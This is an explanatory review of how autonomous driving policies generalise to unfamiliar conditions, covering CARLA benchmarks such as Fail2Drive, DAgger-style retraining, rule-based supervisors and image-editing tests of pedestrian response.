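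Mallak and Maalouf use the autumn policy as an example of well-chosen data replacing quantity. A single drive did almost as well as five in summer, but it is unclear what made that drive a good choice. They also report a loss of 84.6% when the season changes from autumn to spring, probably for this policy. If so, a policy that could drive in some conditions almost completely failed in another that differed by one factor.

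They also conclude that winter training is best when one factor changes, while summer training is best overall. The winter policy scored 98.0% after a single change and the summer policy 65.5%, but the two policies faced different changes. Of the other 15 conditions in the main table, only the same road with animals instead of cars differs from a snowy winter day on a country road by a single factor. The summer policy's single changes include a town and darkness. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, but the first probably reflects the switch from cars to animals rather than single changes in general. The overall averages for winter and summer training were only 1.5 points apart.

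The study also trained the BLIP-2 policy in two or three environments to test the effect of more varied data. Adding country nights to the summer-day training data raised success in a dry daytime town from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the new data contained no towns. Success fell slightly in the original environment, from 100% to 98.3%. It also fell on country roads at night with animals, from 86.2% to 80.8%, although the policy had trained on country roads at night.

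The third training environment was the dry town. With it, success rose from 80.7% to 93.1% in the wet town and from 63.6% to 87.5% in the dry town with animals, but fell from 99.1% to 94.1% in winter with snow. Across the ten test conditions with published results for all three policies, success averaged 94.0% with one training environment, 92.2% with two and 95.2% with three. Adding environments helped mainly when they supplied a kind of scene missing from the earlier training. The table doesn't give the amount of training data for each policy, so some of the gain may have come from more data.

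### Easy, medium and hard weather in CARLA

Counting how many conditions change ignores how severe each change is, so a drizzle counts the same as a downpour. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) graded severity instead. Their policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward rather than copying a driver. Each policy trained in one fixed highway scenario in CARLA and then drove in easy, medium and hard weather, and on unfamiliar road layouts with roundabouts, tunnels and narrow roads.

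The June 2026 study of shifts by Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed these results. The original publication gave the training performance only as curves, so Wibowo and colleagues read approximate values off the graphs. The returns below are total rewards, not percentages.

| Method | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | New layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 |
| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 |
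| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 |
| DrQ-v2 | 90 | 38 | 8.7 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| CURL | 87 | 34 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| SGQN | 49 | 36 | 30 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 |

The average over the seven methods falls from 77 in training to 55, 36 and 18 at the three levels of weather difficulty. Four of the seven decline at every step, and the other three each rise once. The average declines more regularly than success did as more factors changed, but the levels are partly a matter of judgement. Yuan and colleagues describe the harder levels as further from the training images but report no measurement of that distance. The medium level consists of heavy and light rain at sunset, and the hard level of two settings with very little light, so the step between them is a change from rain to darkness.

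New layouts hurt more than hard weather for six of the seven methods, and the average return on new layouts is only 7. The BLIP-2 policy also had difficulty with new towns. *RL-ViGen* lists the weather for the layout test as heavy rain at sunset in the main text but as the training weather in the appendix, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the layout alone. Even if it was raining, the average is far below the 36 for medium weather, which includes the same rain.

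PIE-G uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the experiment also tests pretrained features. PIE-G did less well in hard weather than SRM, which has no pretrained network but removes random parts of the image's frequency content during training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains mostly detailed pictures and prepares a network poorly for dark, low-detail scenes. The BLIP-2 policy's 92.1% at night does not necessarily contradict this, because BLIP-2 is a much larger network with different training, and the CARLA policies also learned by trial and error from images of only 84 by 84 pixels. Knowing only that a policy uses a pretrained network is not enough to predict how it will do in the dark.

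DrQ shows how a relative measure can mislead. It lost about 40% of its return in hard weather, the smallest percentage loss of the seven, and Wibowo and colleagues describe it as comparatively consistent. But it also had the lowest return in training. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ had learned to choose much the same actions whatever the image showed. If so, a change in how the road looked would have little effect on its actions.

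### What a count of changes leaves out

In Mallak and Maalouf's table, one change (to a town) left the BLIP-2 policy with 60.6%, while three changes (to winter, snow and animals) left it with 98.7%. Counting changes this way gives each factor the same weight, and the total depends on how the factors are listed. For example, winter and snow count as two changes although they usually arrive together on a country road, while a town counts as one although it brings junctions, buildings, parked cars and pedestrians.

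Counting the changed conditions also treats both directions of a change as the same, though their effects on driving performance may differ. Performance fell by 31.0% on average when going from day to night and by 67.4% when going from night to day. The two figures may come from different policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is no reason to expect the drops to be equal. Night recordings contain little information about the parts of the scene that headlights don't reach.

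Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that their factors are coarse and propose finer, possibly continuous ones. The simplest improvement for a tester is to publish the result for every condition, as they did for the BLIP-2 policies, because the averages by number of changes depend heavily on which conditions are available. Some important differences would still not be counted. Two towns in different countries are at distance zero if the season, weather, time and traffic types match, and an animal at the roadside counts as a single change, as does an animal in the car's lane.

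## The same route with and without an unfamiliar obstacle

When a test changes the whole town or season, it is hard to tell which part of the scene caused a failure. A simulator allows a more direct comparison because it can run the same road and traffic twice with a single object changed. Researchers tested policies in CARLA for more than eight years before a benchmark there used this design.

### From new towns to familiar situations

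In *CARLA* (2017), Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced the simulator and a test of generalisation. They trained policies in one small town in a few kinds of weather, then tested them in a second town, in new weather, and in both together. The performance of the policy trained by imitation dropped far more in the new town than in the new weather. Later policies also had trouble with new towns and road layouts. A run counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time, even if it hit something on the way.

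Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. It kept the division into familiar and new towns and weather, but counted any run with a serious collision as a failure. They also repeated each test with empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. Success fell sharply in dense traffic, even in the training town.

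A new town changes the street layout, buildings and junctions at once. Later CARLA benchmarks focused instead on predefined traffic situations, such as a construction site in the lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Bench2Drive contains 44 types of situation. These benchmarks show more clearly which tasks a policy can handle, but Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that most policies train on the same types of situation, built from the same small set of 3D models. A high score may therefore reflect memory of those situations rather than a general ability to drive around obstacles.

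### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive, published in April 2026, consists of 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair is ordinary and uses standard CARLA content. The other has the same start, goal, road and traffic, but with one of 17 new types of change. For instance, a crocodile or a zebra crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. Developers may pretrain a policy on any general collection of images and text, but may not train it on the benchmark's routes, situations or objects.

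The benchmark uses Bench2Drive's driving score (DS), which combines progress with penalties, and its success rate (SR), which counts only routes without an infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{HM}=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{DS}\cdot \mathrm{SR}}{\mathrm{DS}+\mathrm{SR}}$$

which is low if either measure is low, and zero if no run succeeds.

The main result is the relative drop from the ordinary routes to the changed ones. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with one front camera, succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary routes and 55.0% of the changed ones:

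$$\frac{55.0-79.3}{79.3}=-30.6\%$$

In percentage points, the loss is 24.3. The table gives both figures for all the policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, averaged over three runs. (The losses in points are arithmetic on the published rates, as are the other sums in this section.)

| Policy | What it receives | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
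| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
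| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The seven learned policies lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate, or 15.0 percentage points. Their harmonic mean fell by 16.3%. Relative and absolute losses in success rate can rank policies differently. UniAD had a larger relative drop than HiP-AD but lost fewer points, because it already failed on nearly two-thirds of the ordinary routes. Orion had the smallest loss by either measure, but it still failed on about half the routes both with and without an unfamiliar obstacle.

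PDMLite-F2D, in the last row, is an expert program that follows hand-written rules. Its near-perfect results show that a car can get through almost all the changed routes, so impossible routes don't explain the learned policies' failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing expert specifically to handle the new situations, so the comparison doesn't show that rules generalise better than learning.

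Pairing also helps because the ordinary Fail2Drive routes were harder than Bench2Drive for some policies. TCP's driving score was 59.9 on Bench2Drive and 24.7 on the ordinary routes, and Orion's was 77.8 and 53.0. If a benchmark had only the changed routes, a reader might blame the new objects for this whole difference. Pairing corrects for this because whatever makes the location difficult is present in both drives. The correction is incomplete for the weakest policies, because a policy that already crashes on the ordinary route can't score much lower on the changed one.

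All the routes are in one town in one simulator, although the town covers 100 square kilometres and includes housing, industry and countryside. The routes are short, averaging 219 metres, so each contains a single situation and its failures are easy to trace. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often such failures would occur on a long trip, where most of the road is uneventful but errors can build up.

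Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA a necessary condition for robustness in the real world, though they don't claim that their numbers apply to real roads. The condition seems reasonable for a policy trained in CARLA but not for every policy, since the network that steered a real car along a street in Munich failed every time with CARLA's images of the same street.

### Four kinds of change

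The 17 types of change fall into four categories. The first requires a behaviour that is rare or absent in the training data, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. The second requires the car to steer round an obstacle with an unfamiliar shape, position or appearance. The third requires slowing or stopping, for instance for an animal or for a stop sign partly covered in snow. The fourth consists of objects that the driver should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road.

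The next table gives the relative change in harmonic mean for the four policies that scored above 70 on the ordinary routes:

| Policy | New behaviour | Steering round obstacles | Slowing or stopping | Irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | −46.6% | −27.1% | −5.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | −64.2% | −32.2% | −9.0% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | −43.9% | −30.6% | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −59.7% | −44.4% | −6.2% | −13.7% |
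| Average | −53.6% | −33.6% | −7.2% | −4.4% |

The percentages can be misleading for the weaker policies. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering round obstacles rose by 84.2%, but only from about 7 to 13.

The routes in the first two columns also differ in difficulty. In three of the four types of situation that need new behaviour, the ordinary route has no obstacle and the car only has to follow the road, so the changed route is harder as well as less familiar. A policy could lose half its score on the changed route mostly because the task is harder. Steering round obstacles is a fairer comparison because the car has to avoid something on both routes. The loss of about a third in that category is probably the better estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

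The policies were much better at slowing for unfamiliar things. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes labelled an animal a pedestrian and drew the bounding box around its legs. This error still leads to the right action, since the car should brake for both.

A few of the recorded failures are milder than they sound. When stop signs were partly covered, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of routes, but the car did stop. CARLA penalized it for stopping too far from the line.

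Irrelevant objects rarely caused a failure, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly around them. The effects were mild, except that PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site outside its lane, as though the site blocked the way.

Each type of situation was tested on only a few routes. The published results are consistent with five pairs of routes for most types and ten for three of them, so the category averages are more reliable than the result for any single type.

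### Shortcuts in construction sites, walls and blocked roads

Cones and warning signs are good candidates for shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right action without being the reason for it. In CARLA's standard construction site, they always appear with an obstacle in the lane, and the expert always changes lanes. A policy could learn "change lanes when something is in the way" or "change lanes when there are cones", and both rules would score the same on the training recordings.

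Changing the construction site can distinguish between the two rules. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0, even though there was still a reason to change lanes. They also placed a mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a construction site has small cones. PlanT 2.0 made a wide evasive manoeuvre, although the mailbox blocked nobody. Together, the two results are most likely explained by a shortcut, in which the policy responds to a small object where a cone would be, whether or not the lane is blocked.

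TransFuser++ seems to have relied on a different cue. Its harmonic mean fell from 33.15 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.74 to 56.12 on the altered construction sites. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had memorised the standard site's appearance in laser scanner data, which SimLingo doesn't use. That is possible, but the two policies also differ in design and training, and TransFuser++ was already failing at most of the standard sites. There were only five pairs of construction routes, so each altered version was tested on just one or two roads.

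The most striking case is a large wall across the road, printed in four out of five cases with a full-size picture of a road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the wall. All four policies fell from a harmonic mean of about 100 to exactly 0, so no run succeeded. SimLingo planned a path into the printed road and correctly identified a car in the picture.

The picture can't fully explain the failures, because one of the five walls shows only bricks and no policy passed that test either. TransFuser++ also had a laser scanner, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. The policies had probably never had to wait at a closed road, since every obstacle in their training data left room to pass.

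The fully blocked road supports this because it has no deceptive picture. Trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole width of the road, and the car again has to wait for a minute. TransFuser++ had the smallest loss, 26.7%, and PlanT 2.0 the largest, 69.5%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly marked a vehicle ahead but planned to drive on at full speed.

The result was similar when people were walking along the lane. The car had to stay behind them or overtake safely, as it would with a slow vehicle, but SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of cases. SimLingo can generate text descriptions of its driving, and here these often referred to following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

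It is unclear whether such sentences cause bad driving. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on the familiar Bench2Drive routes with and without its text. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. On the pedestrian routes, the false description may have caused the bad driving, or both may have come from the same misreading of the scene.

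A policy can fail without relying on a shortcut. If it was trained without examples of waiting, it may have no suitable action to take, whatever cue it uses to recognise an obstacle. Removing the cones shows that a policy used the wrong cue for an action it had already learned, whereas the blocked road mainly shows that it lacked the action. Training on more varied construction sites might correct the cue but would do little to supply the missing action.

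### Knowing where everything is

The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 a list of the objects around the car, with their true positions, and the network plans a path from the list. It receives no images, so poor light or an unfamiliar texture can't make it miss a hay bale. If failing to see the obstacle were the only problem, PlanT 2.0 should have done nearly as well on the changed routes as on the ordinary ones.

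PlanT 2.0 gets the correct positions of objects from the simulator, but it had the largest relative drop in success of the seven learned policies. On the changed routes it did worse than TransFuser++, which has to detect objects from its sensors. PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 58.0% of these routes, compared with 95.3% for PDMLite-F2D, which also works from the simulator's own data. Besides having correct positions, a policy therefore has to have learned that a car can't drive through occupied space. PlanT 2.0 seems to have learned particular arrangements of objects instead.

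This rules out perception as the only cause of the failures, but some errors by the policies with cameras clearly begin there. TransFuser++ can fail in perception or after it. In one example, its laser measurements plainly showed an obstacle, but the network marked no object. In the example with the truck, it marked the vehicle and drove on anyway.

The list of objects that PlanT 2.0 receives can be accurate and still be unfamiliar. A row of hay bales across both lanes produces a combination of sizes and positions that never occurred in training. The experiment therefore removes the difficulty of perceiving the obstacle, but the input still differs from the training data.

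### Training on near-collisions

If a policy lacks examples of dangerous situations, DAgger can provide them by letting the policy drive into such situations and having an expert supply the correct actions. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) did this with a version of SimLingo in *RoG-DAgger*. They found that its original training data contained few moments close to a collision, while its own driving on Bench2Drive produced many. About 78% of the failures they analysed there involved a collision.

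Their first finding was that the usual expert is often a poor example to imitate in these moments. PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that many CARLA policies are trained to copy, mostly responds to a predicted collision by braking along its planned route. Zhong and colleagues took 9,565 recorded states from the two seconds before a takeover and calculated whether the car would still hit something if it followed PDM-Lite's plan from there. It would have done so in 29.6% of them.

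RoG-DAgger changes the expert in three ways. When braking isn't enough, the expert also tries paths shifted sideways, in steps of 20 centimetres up to 3 metres, and uses a simple model of the car's motion to check each one for collisions. It takes over close to the last moment when one of these manoeuvres would still work, so the policy gets examples from dangerous positions. It also plans only around vehicles that the policy's camera can see, so that it doesn't brake for hidden ones.

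Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 samples on CARLA's standard training routes, without using anything from Fail2Drive, and trained the policy further on a mixture of new and old data. The results on Fail2Drive are as follows:

| | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary routes | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Success on changed routes | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| HM, new behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 |
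| HM, steering round obstacles | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| HM, slowing or stopping | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| HM, irrelevant objects | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The four lower rows are for the changed routes. The relative drop in success shrank from 30.6% to 17.5%, almost entirely because success improved on the changed routes. The two policies would have seemed about equally good if tested only on ordinary routes.

RoG-DAgger improved most on fully blocked roads, where the losses had been largest. It succeeded on 80% of them, although the new training data contained no such situation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a general tendency to slow down when something is in its path. It also did better than SimLingo on custom obstacles that were absent from its training, with a harmonic mean of about 39 compared with 11.90.

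RoG-DAgger succeeded with the wall in only one case out of five. In a published example, it appears to have recognised the wall only at close range and then braked too little. Its success at construction sites fell from 100% on the ordinary routes to 40% on the altered ones, so the extra training doesn't seem to have removed the dependence on familiar cues. When the construction site was beside the road, where the driver should do nothing, success fell from 100% to 60%. Zhong and colleagues think the policy had become too cautious and ran out of time.

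The published percentages match a single run of each route, so the improvement from 55% to 66% amounts to about 11 routes, and a repeat could differ by several. The SimLingo figures come from Gerstenecker and colleagues, whose version can generate text, while Zhong and colleagues used a different language model and switched the text off. Before the extra training, their version had a 66.4% success rate on Bench2Drive, compared with 67.3% for the original, so these changes probably matter little, but the Fail2Drive comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the extra training.

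Their tests on Bench2Drive offer some support for the changes to the expert. Conventional DAgger with PDM-Lite had a success rate of 66.7%, hardly better than no extra training, while the full method reached 73.5%. The modified expert drives worse than PDM-Lite, with a success rate of 81.8% compared with 92.3%, largely because it ignores vehicles outside the camera's view, but a policy with the same view can imitate it more successfully.

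### Better policies and much the same drop

Newer policies have since reached higher scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAgent0*, list five that were not in the original comparison:

| Policy | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 28.8% |
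| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The average drop is 21.8%, almost the same as for the original seven. BridgeDrive is the most informative case, because it nearly matches the rule-based expert on the ordinary routes but is 20 points behind it on the changed ones. It handles almost all of the familiar situations but only three-quarters of the unfamiliar ones.

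AutoAgent0 leaves the driving policy unchanged and adds a supervisor. Separate detectors list the objects around the car, and hand-written rules check each planned path for collisions. If no path passes, a general vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as waiting, reversing or passing on one side, and the rules check that too. With this supervisor, SparseDriveV2's success on the changed routes rose from 52.7% to 81.0%, and the gap between the unchanged and changed routes shrank from 21.3 points to 4.7.

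PlanT 2.0 appeared to lack an explicit rule against driving into occupied space, but rules alone were not enough. With only the path check, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but average success over both kinds of route also fell slightly, from 63.4% to 60.0%. A car that stops safely but never starts moving again also fails the route. The full system's average success was 83.4%, rising to 90.3% when the simulator supplied the true positions of objects, so better perception does help once a system has a sound way of using it.

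Liu and colleagues trained additional detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles on CARLA data and did not measure their contribution separately, so part of the gain may come from these detectors. They also used some of the benchmark's routes for calibration, but this seems to have had little effect on the result, since the system still raised success from 52.5% to 85.0% on the 80 changed routes not used for calibration. The vision-language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which would be a serious delay in real traffic.

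The highest scores come from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*. Their system also leaves the driving policy unchanged but can replace part of the policy's output. For example, the policy may keep control of the steering while a hand-designed merging routine controls the speed. They built the system on other CARLA routes and tested it on Fail2Drive without adjustment. It raised SimLingo's success rate, averaged over ordinary and changed routes, from 67.2% to 80.0%.

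AI coding agents then analysed drives on 68 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes and revised the program. After the revision, SimLingo reached 92.0% and BridgeDrive 96.5%. Another policy, AutoMoT, improved from 68.9% to 94.7% on the other 132 routes, so the benefit was not limited to the routes the agents had analysed.

But the benchmark has only 17 types of change, and the routes kept out of the revision come from those same types. The 80.0% from before the revision is therefore more useful for judging how the system handles something new. After the revision, Fail2Drive was partly familiar, as Bench2Drive was for the policies that trained on its types of situation. Whether the revision breaks the rule against training on Fail2Drive is debatable, since the networks' weights stayed the same.

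## Removing the pedestrian or darkening the scene

A simulator can run the same street with and without an obstacle, but a recording of a real street contains only one version. Image editing can supply the other. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test called the Check-Up, which gave six released policies the same real frames in three versions: as recorded, with a pedestrian erased, and with a filter that makes day look like night. If a policy's plan depends on the pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian should change the plan. The filter provides a comparison because it changes the whole image but leaves the pedestrian in place.

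LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were trained on NAVSIM's recordings. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, was trained on the data behind NAVSIM and on nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on the company's own fleet data and on public datasets related to both NAVSIM and nuScenes. SimLingo was trained in CARLA. Frames from nuScenes are therefore out-of-distribution for four of the six policies, while NAVSIM scenes are out-of-distribution only for SimLingo. The Check-Up used both sources, so interpreting a result requires knowing which one it came from.

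### How the edits work

To erase a pedestrian, Yang and colleagues projected the person's annotated position into the image, traced the outline with a segmentation network, and used another network to fill the area with plausible background. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses a laser scanner, so they deleted the person's laser points too. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 use several cameras, and the researchers kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in the front camera alone.

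The night filter reduces brightness and colour and adds a blue tint and noise. Before adding the tint and noise, it changes a brightness of $x$, from 0 to 1, to $0.45\,x^{2.2}$. White drops to 0.45 and a mid-grey of 0.5 drops to about 0.10. The filter adds no headlights, street lamps or glare, so it is only a rough imitation of night.

A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the darkened ones. Erasing mostly worked, but in the roughly 10% of darkened images where the detector missed the pedestrian, the filter may have hidden the person as well as changing the light.

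A policy might also react to a smudge left by the editing. Yang and colleagues pasted similar patches onto empty road and found that these shifted the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did. The editing could instead make the pedestrian's effect on a plan look smaller than it is, because the fill covers little more than the person's outline and may leave a shadow. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and people rated its results well above those of two alternatives.

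### Two distances between plans

Each plan gives the car's position every tenth of a second for 2.5 seconds. The difference between two plans $X$ and $Y$ is the average distance between their positions at the same moment,

$$\bar D(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\lVert X_t-Y_t\rVert$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of moments. The change due to the pedestrian, $F$, is the distance between the plans from the original and the erased image:

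$$F=\bar D(X^{\text{original}},X^{\text{erased}})$$

The change due to the lighting, $I$, is the same distance with the darkened image in place of the erased one.

Suppose a policy plans to drive straight ahead at 4.0 m/s in the original image, at 4.2 m/s with the pedestrian erased, and at 4.8 m/s in the dark. After $t$ seconds, the first two plans are $0.2t$ metres apart. Since $t$ averages 1.25 over the 2.5 seconds, $F$ is $0.2\times1.25$, or 0.25 metres. $I$ compares the original plan with the one in the dark, so it is $0.8\times1.25$, or 1 metre. The ratio of $F$ to $I$ is 0.25, which means darkening the scene moved the plan four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did.

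The published ratios divide the average $F$ by the average $I$. These results are for nuScenes frames:

| Policy | Planned distance, relative to the human driver's | Ratio of $F$ to $I$ | Planned speed in the dark | Clearance from the pedestrian in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |
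| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |

Erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits the detector had confirmed, the ratio was 0.30 to 0.64.

However, a ratio below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter changes every pixel while the pedestrian fills a small part of the image. The ratio also depends on the filter's strength, and the test used only one setting. Human drivers may also reasonably plan differently at night.

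The direction of the change is more worrying, because DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive faster and pass closer to the pedestrian in the dark, when a careful driver would slow down. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, the two policies for which nuScenes is familiar, hardly changed their speed. Unfamiliar light may harm planning more when the streets and cameras are unfamiliar too, but those two policies are also much larger and use more cameras, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity explains the difference.

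### When the pedestrian is on the planned path

Many pedestrians near a car require no reaction, so a small $F$ is often correct. Yang and colleagues looked for cases that did require one in 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was stationary in most of these scenes, so the team ran every scene at the recorded speed and again with the speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s, using the same images. Six policies, 246 scenes and three speeds make 4,428 combinations.

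In 787 of these, the plan made without the pedestrian would have brought the car within a metre of them. Yang and colleagues counted a response as real avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre on average and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) qualified.

The half-metre thresholds could miss a gentle response, but for every policy the median change was at most 3 centimetres in clearance and 8 centimetres in planned distance. By comparison, braking at 3 m/s² from 8 m/s would shorten a 2.5-second path by more than nine metres.

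Five of the six policies had trained on data like these scenes, so unfamiliar images can't be the general reason for the missing response, though they could explain why a policy fails in a scene redrawn as a desert.

The changed speeds complicate this conclusion. The view from a waiting car combined with a speed of 8 m/s is an odd input, especially for AutoVLA, which receives four successive frames from each camera. At the recorded speeds, which don't create this mismatch, 53 plans needed a reaction and one response was real avoidance. That is again 1.9%, but even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

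Of the 121 plans that moved at the recorded speeds, 43 increased the clearance to the pedestrian and 42 decreased it. SimLingo's plans moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. If those counts use the same definition as the totals, the other five policies moved away 30 times and closer 10 times. Most moves towards the pedestrian would then come from SimLingo, the only policy for which the images were unfamiliar, while the others would mostly have failed by not responding.

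All these plans come from an open-loop test. A moving car would plan again a moment later, with the pedestrian closer and larger in the image, and might brake then. But it would have little time, because the pedestrians on the car's path in the nuScenes frames were 5 to 12 metres ahead, and a car at 8 m/s covers 12 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also combined four equally weighted measures of safety into a score from −1 to 1: whether the car avoids contact, its smallest clearance, how long it stays out of the pedestrian's personal space, and its average clearance. On the nuScenes frames, the policies scored 0.00 to 0.10 higher when they could see the pedestrian, while the human driver's recorded path scored 0.57 higher than the plans made without the pedestrian. The equal weighting is their own choice, and a human's path differs from a policy's plan for many reasons besides the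 pedestrian. The plain clearance figures are easier to interpret and show the same pattern.

### Where the response gets lost

A policy may fail to detect a pedestrian, or detect one and not use the information. Manalu and colleagues tested three models that output reasons as text before planning a path, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. They erased the object cited in a model's text, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again on the edited image. The new text never described the erased object as present, but the planned path didn't always match the new reasons. Even on unedited images, Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the side stated in its text in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 66 of 74 for AutoVLA on the same data set. For Alpamayo-1.5 at least, part of the problem seems to arise after the object has been recognised.

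Lighting may already dominate in the image encoder, before any planning. In *SparseWAM*, a separate team (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edited NAVSIM images and measured how far the internal representations of four image encoders shifted. In three general-purpose encoders, removing the vehicle ahead or inserting a pedestrian had 0.19 to 0.43 times the effect of night and rain. The ratio was 1.41 for an encoder that the team had trained to plan and to judge the safety of plans. Training can evidently make road users affect the representation more than lighting and weather do, although the experiment did not test whether the plans then avoided the pedestrian.

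In a project at Carnegie Mellon University, students made the opposite edit by inserting jaywalkers into 144 scenes. They tested RAP, the planner that did best of the three policies in the BridgeSim experiment. RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 48.6% of scenes at 3 m/s and in 7.6% at 7.5 m/s. When the students changed the acceleration input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s², the figure at 3 m/s rose to 96.5%. They concluded that RAP can stop but doesn't get enough of a braking signal from the image. The result supports only the first claim, because a car that kept braking at that rate from 3 m/s would stop after 2.25 metres whether or not anyone was there.

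The analysis of the training data is more useful. The strongest braking in 103,173 scenes was 4.84 m/s², so RAP had no examples of an emergency stop. The streets in such a test may be familiar even though the training data lacks the necessary action, just as the CARLA policies had no examples of waiting at a blocked road.

*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted moving pedestrians into 88 reconstructed nuScenes scenes. The average driving score of seven policies fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The pedestrians were steered towards a collision, so the lower score reflects a harder task as well as any failure to respond to them.

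Other researchers avoid image editing. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes tests in CARLA that remove one object at a time from PlanT 2.0's list and measure how the driving changes. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) alters a planner's internal data about each road user. These methods leave no smudges or shadows, but they can't test whether a policy would have detected the person. No reply to the Check-Up seems to have appeared yet.

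### Good scores without a reaction

A policy can do well on a familiar test because it makes no error or because its error has no consequences in that test. A policy that plans a short path past every crossing will rarely reach a pedestrian within a few seconds, so it will score well without reacting to anyone. On the 246 NAVSIM scenes near pedestrians, DiffusionDrive scored 0.775 out of 1 and LTF scored 0.774, ranking second and third of the six policies. Yang and colleagues describe both as safe because they plan short paths.

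The open-loop error on nuScenes, which measures distance from the human driver's path, hides the problem in a different way. Erasing the pedestrian changed this error by no more than 7 centimetres for any policy.

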